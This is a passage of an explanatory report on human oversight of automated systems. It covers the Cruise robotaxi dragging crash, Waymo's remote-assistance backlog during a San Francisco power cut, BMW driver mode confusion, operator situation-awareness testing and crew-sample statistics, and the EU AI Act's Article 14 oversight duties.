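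After a collision, the software estimated what the car had hit, on which side and how badly, and chose a manoeuvre to match. The estimate depended on what the car had been tracking just before the impact, when its bodywork hid much of the pedestrian from its laser sensors. The software classified a frontal impact as a side impact, and the car tried to leave the traffic lane, which its designers intended it to do after some collisions. Engineers call the state the car reaches after such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition, although Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop, not necessarily the one with the lowest risk.

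The car didn't need to pull over, because it was already in the lane beside the kerb. An error involving its map contributed to the manoeuvre, and Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car failed to identify which lane it was in. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it stopped early because her body was holding back a wheel and the software treated the slipping wheel as a fault in the car. One camera showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

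Exponent found no hardware or software failure. It also conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking.

The car's programmed response to a collision contributed to the dragging, so learned perception was not solely to blame. A deep learning model predicted how people and vehicles would move, but the collision response used thresholds and set categories. Better tracking might have led to the right category, but a rule to stay still after hitting an unidentified object would have prevented the dragging even with bad tracking. Cruise's repair changed the response, and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, records a November 2023 recall because the collision software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

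### What the remote staff could see

The car had no remote driver. Its software could connect it to contractors in Arizona, who helped when it had a problem, and within 5 seconds of the impact they were receiving slightly delayed video and sound. By then the car was moving again. It had started moving a twentieth of a second after stopping, so nobody had time to object.

The evidence that the remote staff knew about the dragging almost immediately is weaker than Koopman suggests. A Cruise employee interviewed the team more than a week later. According to the employee's notes, one operator described the pedestrian landing on the car's hood and said that the bumps were visible and audible, while another recalled that the car had already begun to pull over. Neither remark establishes that the operator knew the woman was under the car as it moved. Quinn Emanuel could not ask the two operators,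 because one declined an interview and the other did not reply. As Fortune (2024) reported, the investigation never established exactly what the team saw.

Even an operator who understood the scene as soon as the video appeared would have had about 4 seconds to stop the car, so remote supervision could have prevented the dragging only if the car had waited for the operator.

The record of the crash then reached people slowly and in pieces. Three minutes after the impact, the car sent a 14-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath. A full 45-second video from nine cameras had been ready since 2:14, but Cruise's system sent no notice of the video until 6:28, after processing the rest of the car's data. Meanwhile, Cruise's communications staff had prepared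 a statement for reporters that the car had stopped completely right after the impact.

### Many cars with the same question

A remote team can also fail when every request is simple. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that driverless taxis stood in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

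Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

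Press reports of stationary cars fit this explanation, but Waymo gave no figures for requests, staff or delays, so outsiders can't check how much of the trouble came from the backlog. The company said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It said it was giving the whole fleet information about regional outages so that cars would cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively, and that it would revise its emergency procedures. Waymo didn't say how many requests the update would prevent. Each confirmation it removes would also have given a person a chance to catch a mistake.

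When the system's behavior changes, other people also need to know. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to handle its cars, and said it would keep revising that training. A firefighter who learned last year that a Waymo car tends to wait at a dark junction may find that the same car behaves differently today.

### Working out the queue

Suppose that a power cut produces 100 requests in 5 minutes, that each takes 30 seconds to answer, and that 5 operators are on duty. The time needed to answer them all is

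100 × 30 / 5 = 600 seconds, or 10 minutes

If the requests arrive evenly, one comes in every 3 seconds, but the team can answer only one every 6 seconds. When the last request arrives, about half of the others are still waiting, and the car that sent it stays stopped for another 5 minutes.

| What changes | Last answer | Wait for the last car |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 6 operators instead of 5 | 8.3 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
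| 10 operators | 5.5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Half the requests never arise | 5.5 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Each answer takes 60 seconds | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |

Preventing half the requests helps as much as doubling the staff, and is probably cheaper. The last row may be the most realistic, because a remote operator takes longer to deal with a car that other cars have boxed in. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis in the power cut were blocking others. Staff may have to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats each car as a separate case.

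The same team would look generously staffed on a normal day, when 5 requests a minute would keep its operators busy half the time. But the requests in a power cut share one cause, like the alarms in an alarm flood. The same is true of requests that follow a snowstorm, a wrong map or a faulty update. A staffing formula that treats each request as independent leaves this out. With 25 requests expected in five minutes, it would put the chance of 100 at practically zero.

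### Drivers who misread their own cars

A remote operator at least knows that the car is driving itself, but people inside partly automated cars are often unsure. Van der Ploeg and colleagues cite a six-month study in which Mica Endsley, who developed the three levels of situation awareness, recorded her own experience driving a Tesla Model S. Mode confusion was her most frequent problem. The control for automatic steering sat just below the turn signal, and several times the car sped up when she meant to change lanes.

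The TNO team tested a BMW 740d on roads around Düsseldorf. Its Personal Pilot can drive the car in a motorway traffic queue at up to 60 km/h while the driver does something else, but the driver has to take over when prompted. The researchers worked out the car's modes from the manual, marked the mode changes that a driver might misunderstand, and then tried some of them.

In one test, the traffic ahead sped up seconds after the automated driving mode, Personal Pilot, came on, and the car prompted the driver to take over. He pressed the accelerator to the floor, but nothing happened. He was touching the steering wheel without gripping it, and in this mode the pedals have no effect until the car detects a grip. Once he gripped the wheel, the car responded. The rule follows an international regulation and prevents a foot that slips onto the pedal from ending automated driving. But with the car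 well placed in its lane and a gap opening ahead, a driver would naturally press the accelerator first. The researchers suggest a spoken or other audible warning that the driver also has to grip the wheel.

In another test, the car displayed a message that Personal Pilot was ending soon as it approached roadworks, but gave no countdown. The driver took the message as an early reminder. Then an alarm sounded and the dashboard flashed. He was watching the road and took over promptly, but a driver who was reading would have had to guess how much time was left.

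The manual's description of another mode led the researchers to believe that the car would switch to hands-off driving automatically when conditions allowed. The car actually displayed that the mode was ready and switched only when the driver let go of the wheel.

This was a pilot test of one car, so it can't show how often drivers have these problems. Other drivers in the tests took over without difficulty when they didn't need the pedals immediately. The test does show that a driver can read the manual closely and still be surprised, and that the surprise can come from a written rule, even in a car with many learned components.

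### Monitoring cars, drones and ships from a distance

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether vibration could help people who monitor vehicles remotely. Eighteen students and research staff at Cranfield University in England watched a simulated driverless car or drone, one at a time. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles closed in on it at 15 metres a second. Eight possible threats surrounded the car on one level, and 14 surrounded the drone at three heights. Participants had to report how many were coming, from where and in what order.

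They did this with camera views alone, with a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each threat, and with both. Everyone completed three trials in each of the six combinations, then rated their own awareness and workload. The awareness score is the sum of the ratings for understanding and available attention, minus the rating for how demanding the situation was.

| Vehicle and display | Self-rated awareness | Workload |
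|---|---|---|
| Car, cameras only | 21.3 | 4.7 |
| Car, vest only | 23.7 | 4.6 |
| Car, both | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| Drone, cameras only | 16.0 | 5.4 |
| Drone, vest only | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Drone, both | 21.5 | 5.8 |

Across the car and the drone, people rated their awareness higher with the vest than with cameras alone. Their understanding, considered separately, improved significantly over cameras alone only when they had both the vest and the cameras. The vest made no significant difference to workload. The drone was harder to monitor than the car.

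The result is promising for a display that shows people where to look, but it is weaker evidence that they will understand an emergency, because a person can feel well informed and be wrong. Participants also had no time limit, never had to intervene, and never monitored a car and a drone together.

The vest's vibrations were also always right, because the simulator had the position of every threat. A vest in real use would depend on the vehicle's own detector. If the remote staff in Arizona had worn one linked to the Cruise car's tracking, it might well have stopped vibrating for the pedestrian just when they needed it.

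Remote operators of ships usually have more time. At 12 knots a ship covers a nautical mile in 5 minutes, so an operator who learns of a stationary vessel three nautical miles ahead has 15 minutes, less the time the ship needs to turn or stop. If the other vessel is approaching at the same speed, the 15 minutes falls to seven and a half. An operator ashore can't feel the ship roll or hear a change in the engine, and may need some of that time to understand the situation.

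Planners are tempted to use the extra time to give each operator more ships. MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned cargo ships that ran from 2012 to 2015, envisioned one operator watching up to six. That may be reasonable when problems come one at a time, but as with the taxis, several ships can need help at once. If all six lose their satellite positions in the same area, and each takes 10 minutes to sort out, the last ship waits 50 minutes for any attention.

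### Defaults, limits, staff and records

A vehicle's default action should be safe even if its diagnosis is wrong. After a collision with something the software can't identify, that usually means staying still until a person has checked. If moving a car with someone underneath does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking the lane for a few minutes, then by the rule for stopping a doubtful action, the car should move only if the chance that someone is there is below about 0.1 per cent. That much confidence isn't justified when the software has just lost track of a pedestrian a few feet away.

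A car that stays still can block traffic, as Cruise's cars had. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for doing this may have influenced the decision to have cars pull over. A stationary car can also be in danger in some places, such as on a railway crossing. Designers can provide for these exceptions, but each should depend on something the car can determine reliably, such as its position on a well-checked map, rather than on its estimate of what it has hit.

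Waiting for a person to answer was a reasonable default for one car at a dark traffic light, but a bad one when hundreds of cars did it. Designers should therefore ask what happens if every vehicle follows the default at once. A car that gets no answer within, say, 30 seconds could leave the junction by a route it has already confirmed is clear, then park. A slow reply would then delay its passenger without leaving the car in the way of a fire engine.

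Operating limits help only if people can use them. The BMW manual lists more than 30 conditions for Personal Pilot. For example, the road has to be dry, the driver can't wear gloves, the car needs enough washer fluid, and the system must not have detected an unusual traffic situation. No driver can keep checking all of these, and the driver can't check the last one at all. The full list belongs in the manual, but on the road the driver needs to know only who is driving now, how many seconds remain, and what to do to take over, which in this car means GRIP WHEEL. If the car can't predict how many seconds remain, it should request an immediate takeover instead of displaying "soon".

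Before deciding how many remote operators to employ, a manager can estimate the queue that would form in the worst case where a single event leaves many cars needing help at once. Hiring for that peak would leave most operators idle on normal days, so it makes sense to reduce the peak first. If all the traffic lights in a district are out, one operator could confirm it and send that answer to every car there. Staff could deal first with cars blocking emergency vehicles, and the company could stop accepting new passengers as soon as waiting times rise, before the streets fill. Updating a tenth of the fleet before the rest would keep one bad update from stopping every car.

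Finally, the staff need a record of what the system perceived, in time to use it. Exponent could reconstruct the San Francisco crash frame by frame because the car had stored its sensor data and predictions. The people on duty needed a much shorter version of that record within seconds.

| What the record should show | What it would have shown in San Francisco |
|---|---|
| What the sensors detected | A pedestrian, then an unidentified object directly ahead |
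| What the software concluded | Side impact |
| What it chose to do | Pull over |
| What the vehicle did | Stopped, then moved about 20 feet with a wheel slipping |
| What the software could not account for | The pedestrian it had been tracking |

The first two lines conflict, because an object directly ahead shouldn't cause a side impact. The last line would have given the remote staff a reason to look at the side camera. The record should also include the software version, so that an operator who sees unfamiliar behaviour can tell whether an update changed it.

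## Testing whether operators understand the system

A record of what a vehicle sensed and did is useful only if the people on duty can make sense of it in the time they have. A designer can test this by giving real operators a simulated emergency, watching what they do, and asking what they think is happening.

### Setting up the test

NRC staff use a guide called NUREG-0711 to review how reactor designers have allowed for human factors. The guide describes in detail how to test whether operators understand the system, and most of the method also suits aircraft, chemical plants and remote operations rooms.

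1. Choose scenarios from the hazard analysis, the designer's list of what can go wrong and how much harm it would do. Include one in which the automation works properly, one in which it acts on bad data, and one in which it only partly succeeds.
2. Simulate the fault itself, which Boeing's test of the 737 MAX did not do, so that the crew gets every alert it would cause, with the same delays as in the real equipment.
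3. Recruit ordinary crews. The NRC wants licensed operators, not instructors or engineers. It rules out people from the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen because they perform well.
4. Train the crews as the plant would, until their performance stops improving, but never on the test scenarios. Tell them only what they would know at the start of a normal shift.
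5. Before the first run, write down what counts as success and when the run ends.
6. Try the whole test on people who will not take part in it. Then give each crew a similar mix of scenarios, in varying order.

The NRC warns against filling a test with scenarios that should end well, that are easy to run on the simulator, or that match the textbook. It also wants tests to include scenarios in which people have to monitor an important automatic system, and scenarios that the procedures do not fully cover.

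Even when crews aren't told what the fault will be, they know they are in a test and expect something to go wrong. They may also want the design to pass, or try harder than usual because someone is watching. Testers, like instructors, can give the fault away. For these reasons, the people who run the test should have had no part in the design, and they should script the answers of anyone the crew might telephone.

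The pass criteria can come from an engineering requirement, an existing system, several earlier systems, or expert judgement. An engineering requirement is the best basis for an emergency, because it depends on how long the plant can go without operator action. A comparison with an older control room shows only that the new one is no worse.

### Right action, wrong reason

Suppose a chemical reactor has a system that injects cold water when temperature sensor T1 reads above 180°C and stops when T1 falls below 150°C. In the test, T1 fails and reads 195°C. The system shuts the feed valve and commands the water valve to open, but the water valve sticks halfway. A second sensor, T2, which the system does not use, reads a normal 140°C. The vessel will overflow in nine minutes. The water valve takes a minute to close, so the crew passes if it commands the valve to close within eight minutes.

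One crew compares T1 with T2, concludes that T1 has failed and closes the valve after four minutes. Another crew also closes it after four minutes, but because the supervisor believes the reactor was too hot and has now cooled down. Both crews pass, but the second still trusts T1 and may rely on it again an hour later.

To tell them apart, the tester can freeze the simulation two minutes after the water starts, blank the screens and have each person answer in writing.

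| Level of awareness | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What has the system done so far? | Shut the feed valve and commanded the water valve to open |
| Perception | What position is the water valve in? | Half open |
| Comprehension | Which reading started the water? | T1 |
| Comprehension | Is the reactor too hot, and how do you know? | Probably not, because T2 is normal |
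| Projection | If nobody acts, when will the system stop the water? | It won't, because T1 is stuck |
| Projection | If you close the valve and the reactor then overheats, will the water restart? | Not until someone presses RESET |

The tester should include questions about equipment that is working normally, because otherwise the questions will draw the crew's attention to T1. After the run, the tester can ask the crew why they closed the valve.

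A crew can understand the fault and still fail, perhaps because the screen with the valve control takes too long to find. The designer should then move the control, because a clearer explanation of T1 would not have helped.

### Measures of understanding and workload

The questions in the table follow Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The tester freezes the simulation at moments the operators can't predict, asks the questions, and compares the answers with the simulator's data.

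Smith, Endsley (Tristan, not Mica) and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, used questions of this kind with 31 volunteers. The volunteers looked after the fuel, radio, autopilot and warning lights of a simplified aircraft. The researchers paused the 24-minute session 12 times and each time asked 18 yes-or-no questions from a bank of 91, such as whether a pump was on, whether a tank's level was rising, or whether the tank would fall below its limit in the next 30 seconds.

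Yes-or-no questions are easy to score, but someone who guesses every answer will get nine of the 18 right on average, and 13 or more about once in 20 attempts. Operators who look things up as they need them may do badly on questions that test memory. Freezing a run to ask questions also gives the crew extra time to think, as it does in training, and a question about T1 may prompt someone to check it when the run resumes. A tester can freeze only some of the runs and check whether those crews then do better or worse than the others.

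The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) avoids interruptions by having operators rate their own understanding and attention after the run. These ratings have the same weakness as the self-ratings in the vibrating-vest experiment. SART is most useful alongside SAGAT, because researchers can then identify crews that rated their understanding highly but gave wrong answers, and so had little reason to look for more evidence.

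Testers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The ratings can show that a display leaves people no time to think. A low rating isn't always a good sign, since a crew may have had less to do because it never noticed the water valve.

Eye tracking records whether and when an operator looked at T2. If nobody in the crew looked at it, they almost certainly did not use it. But looking at it is only weak evidence of understanding, as the experiment with 747-400 pilots showed.

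Other eye measurements, such as pupil size, are harder to interpret. In *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants*, Pei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used SAGAT, SART and eye tracking with 30 people in a simulated armoured vehicle. They treated wide pupils as a sign of close attention, but the beginners had wider pupils than the skilled participants and scored lower on both questionnaires. Wide pupils can also indicate a heavy mental load. The paper's abstract reports that experienced operators had better situation awareness, although the difference was not statistically significant.

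Smith and colleagues wanted a measure that would work without pauses. Their volunteers wore sensors that recorded brain activity, blood flow in the brain, heartbeat, breathing, sweating and eye movements. The researchers built models to predict each person's score from these signals. They reported Q², the share of the variation in scores that a model predicts in data it has not seen. A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average every time.

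| Score predicted | Q² |
|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 |
| Projection | 0.26 |
| All three together | 0.36 |

All four models did better than models built on shuffled scores. But the sensors were not useful in practice for predicting comprehension, which matters most in a test of diagnosis. Each single-level score came from only six yes-or-no questions, so some of the difficulty may come from the scores rather than the sensors.

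For now, the pass criteria should be based on what happened to the plant and what the operators could correctly say about it. The other measures can help explain a failure.

### How many crews?

Suppose each crew has the same chance *p* of failing, and one crew's result doesn't affect another's. The chance that *n* crews all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which a perfect result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

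(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 12 crews, *p* is about 22 per cent. Even if all 12 succeed, the test does not rule out a design with which one crew in five would fail.

| Crews tested, all successful | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failure among 12 crews raises the upper limit on the failure rate considerably, to 34 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 473 crews if one of them fails.

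Few organisations have 299 crews, and running 12 crews 25 times each would not produce 300 independent results, because only each crew's first run is a surprise and the crew brings the same beliefs to every run. Combining results from different scenarios can also mislead, since good results on easy scenarios would hide a high failure rate on a hard one.

The same calculation applies to understanding. Suppose all 12 crews keep the vessel from overflowing, but in four crews nobody can say that T1 started the water. The upper limit is 22 per cent for overflowing the vessel and 61 per cent for misunderstanding what happened. Reporting only the first figure would make the design look much better than it is.

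Small tests are still worth running because they usually find common problems. If 30 per cent of crews would misread a display, the chance that at least one of 12 crews will misread it is nearly 99 per cent. But if a design causes one crew in ten to fail, there is a 28 per cent chance that 12 runs will show no failures.

### What human reliability analysis adds

Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate failure rates that are too low to measure in a simulator. The analyst divides the response into steps, such as noticing the rising level, deciding that T1 is wrong and closing the valve, then estimates the chance of failure at each step. In many methods, the analyst starts with a base rate and multiplies it by factors for conditions that make the step harder.

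Suppose the base rate for a wrong diagnosis is 1 in 100, stress doubles it, and a misleading display makes it ten times higher. The estimate is

0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.20, or 20 per cent

A better display would reduce it to 2 per cent. The designer can learn this before there is a simulator to test, and can include the result in the same risk calculation as the chance of a pump failing. The method's main weakness is that the multipliers depend heavily on judgement.

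Crew tests can check high estimates of the failure rate better than low ones. If the true rate is 20 per cent, 12 crews will all succeed about 7 per cent of the time, so a perfect result would suggest that the analyst was too pessimistic. If the rate is 2 per cent, they will all succeed 78 per cent of the time, and the analyst would learn little from it.

In the Halden tube-rupture study, the analysts' predictions only partly matched the crews' performance. Analysts could often identify the hardest actions, but they did not always foresee what would make them hard, and their estimates of the probability of failure for the same action could differ by a factor of ten or more. With 14 crews, the study was too small to check low estimates. Even if every crew succeeds at an action, the upper limit on its probability of failure is 19 per cent, which is consistent with predictions of both 1 in 100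 and 1 in 1,000.

The method is therefore more useful for deciding which actions to redesign or test first than for proving that a failure is rare. The NRC wants designers to check the analyst's assumptions in crew tests, including those about how crews will diagnose the fault, before anyone calculates the final risk figures.

### Approval of reactors and aircraft

NUREG-0711 calls the full crew test integrated system validation. Before this test, the designer checks that operators have every display and control they need, and that each follows human factors guidelines. During the test, crews work on a simulator that closely reproduces the finished control room. If they fail a pass/fail measure, the designer should fix the problem before the NRC accepts the design.

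The NRC's approval scheme is the most thorough described here, but it sets no minimum number of crews. It also lets the applicant propose which measures decide whether the design passes and which only help to explain the results. The applicant has to measure situation awareness, but if that measure is only explanatory, a control room could pass even if its crews did the right thing without understanding why. The NRC also has applicants record the limits of their tests, for example that crews in a simulator don't have to choose between safety and keeping the plant productive.

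For large aircraft, the main rule is 25.1302, which exists in similar American and European versions. The manufacturer must show that trained pilots can safely do the tasks the equipment is meant for. The equipment must behave predictably, let pilots intervene and, as far as practicable, help them manage foreseeable mistakes. EASA proposed changes to its version and the accompanying guidance in November 2022. The version that applies to an aircraft depends largely on when its manufacturer applied for approval.

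The rule covers much of what a pilot needs from automation, but it does not set a pass rate or the number of crews to test. GAMA noted in 2023 that manufacturers had guidance on identifying how a failure would affect pilots, but none on validating their assumptions about how pilots would respond. It recommended testing each assumption alone and in combination with other cockpit systems, including those the new design leaves unchanged.

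Under the guidance for 25.1302, manufacturers test more when a pilot's task is critical or the equipment is new, complex or closely connected to other systems. This is a sensible use of limited simulator time. But a small addition to a familiar system may receive little testing even if it can act in a way pilots have never seen, as the 737 MAX's trim software could.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

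Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises it, the people in charge should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

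Article 14 requires a provider to make these things possible, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, but it does not specify what share of operators must succeed at them in a test. A provider could supply a working stop button and a manual that warns about automation bias without learning whether anyone would press the button at the right time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias.

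A stop button is also unsuitable for some emergency systems. At Three Mile Island, cutting back the cooling was the dangerous act. If an AI-based system controlled such cooling, its designer would have to justify a delay or lock on the button, and crew tests would be the best evidence.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The December 2027 date applies to safety components of critical infrastructure, because Annex III covers those used in managing critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. The National Law Review also gives December 2027 for critical infrastructure.

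| Where the AI is a safety component | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, gas, heating or water supply, road traffic management, critical digital infrastructure | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as lifts and pressure equipment, if they need outside assessment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | No, but the Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
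| Aircraft and cars | No, but the Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes certain new rules for them | Since 27 July 2026 |

Article 14 therefore does not apply directly to many of the systems people think of first, such as automatic braking in cars and Autoland in aircraft, even when they use AI.

The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component. The term now covers any component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. According to the explanatory text, a system meant only to assist users does not have a safety function. The provider of a diagnostic aid might claim that exemption, but the aid could still qualify under the second part of the definition because a wrong diagnosis can endanger people.

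The law also softened the duty to train staff. Employers and providers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

Most AI systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt until their design changes significantly, and manufacturers can keep selling the same model. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. It is unclear whether retraining a network counts as a significant change if the rest of the design stays the same. The designer should still repeat the crew tests if the retrained network acts in different situations than before.
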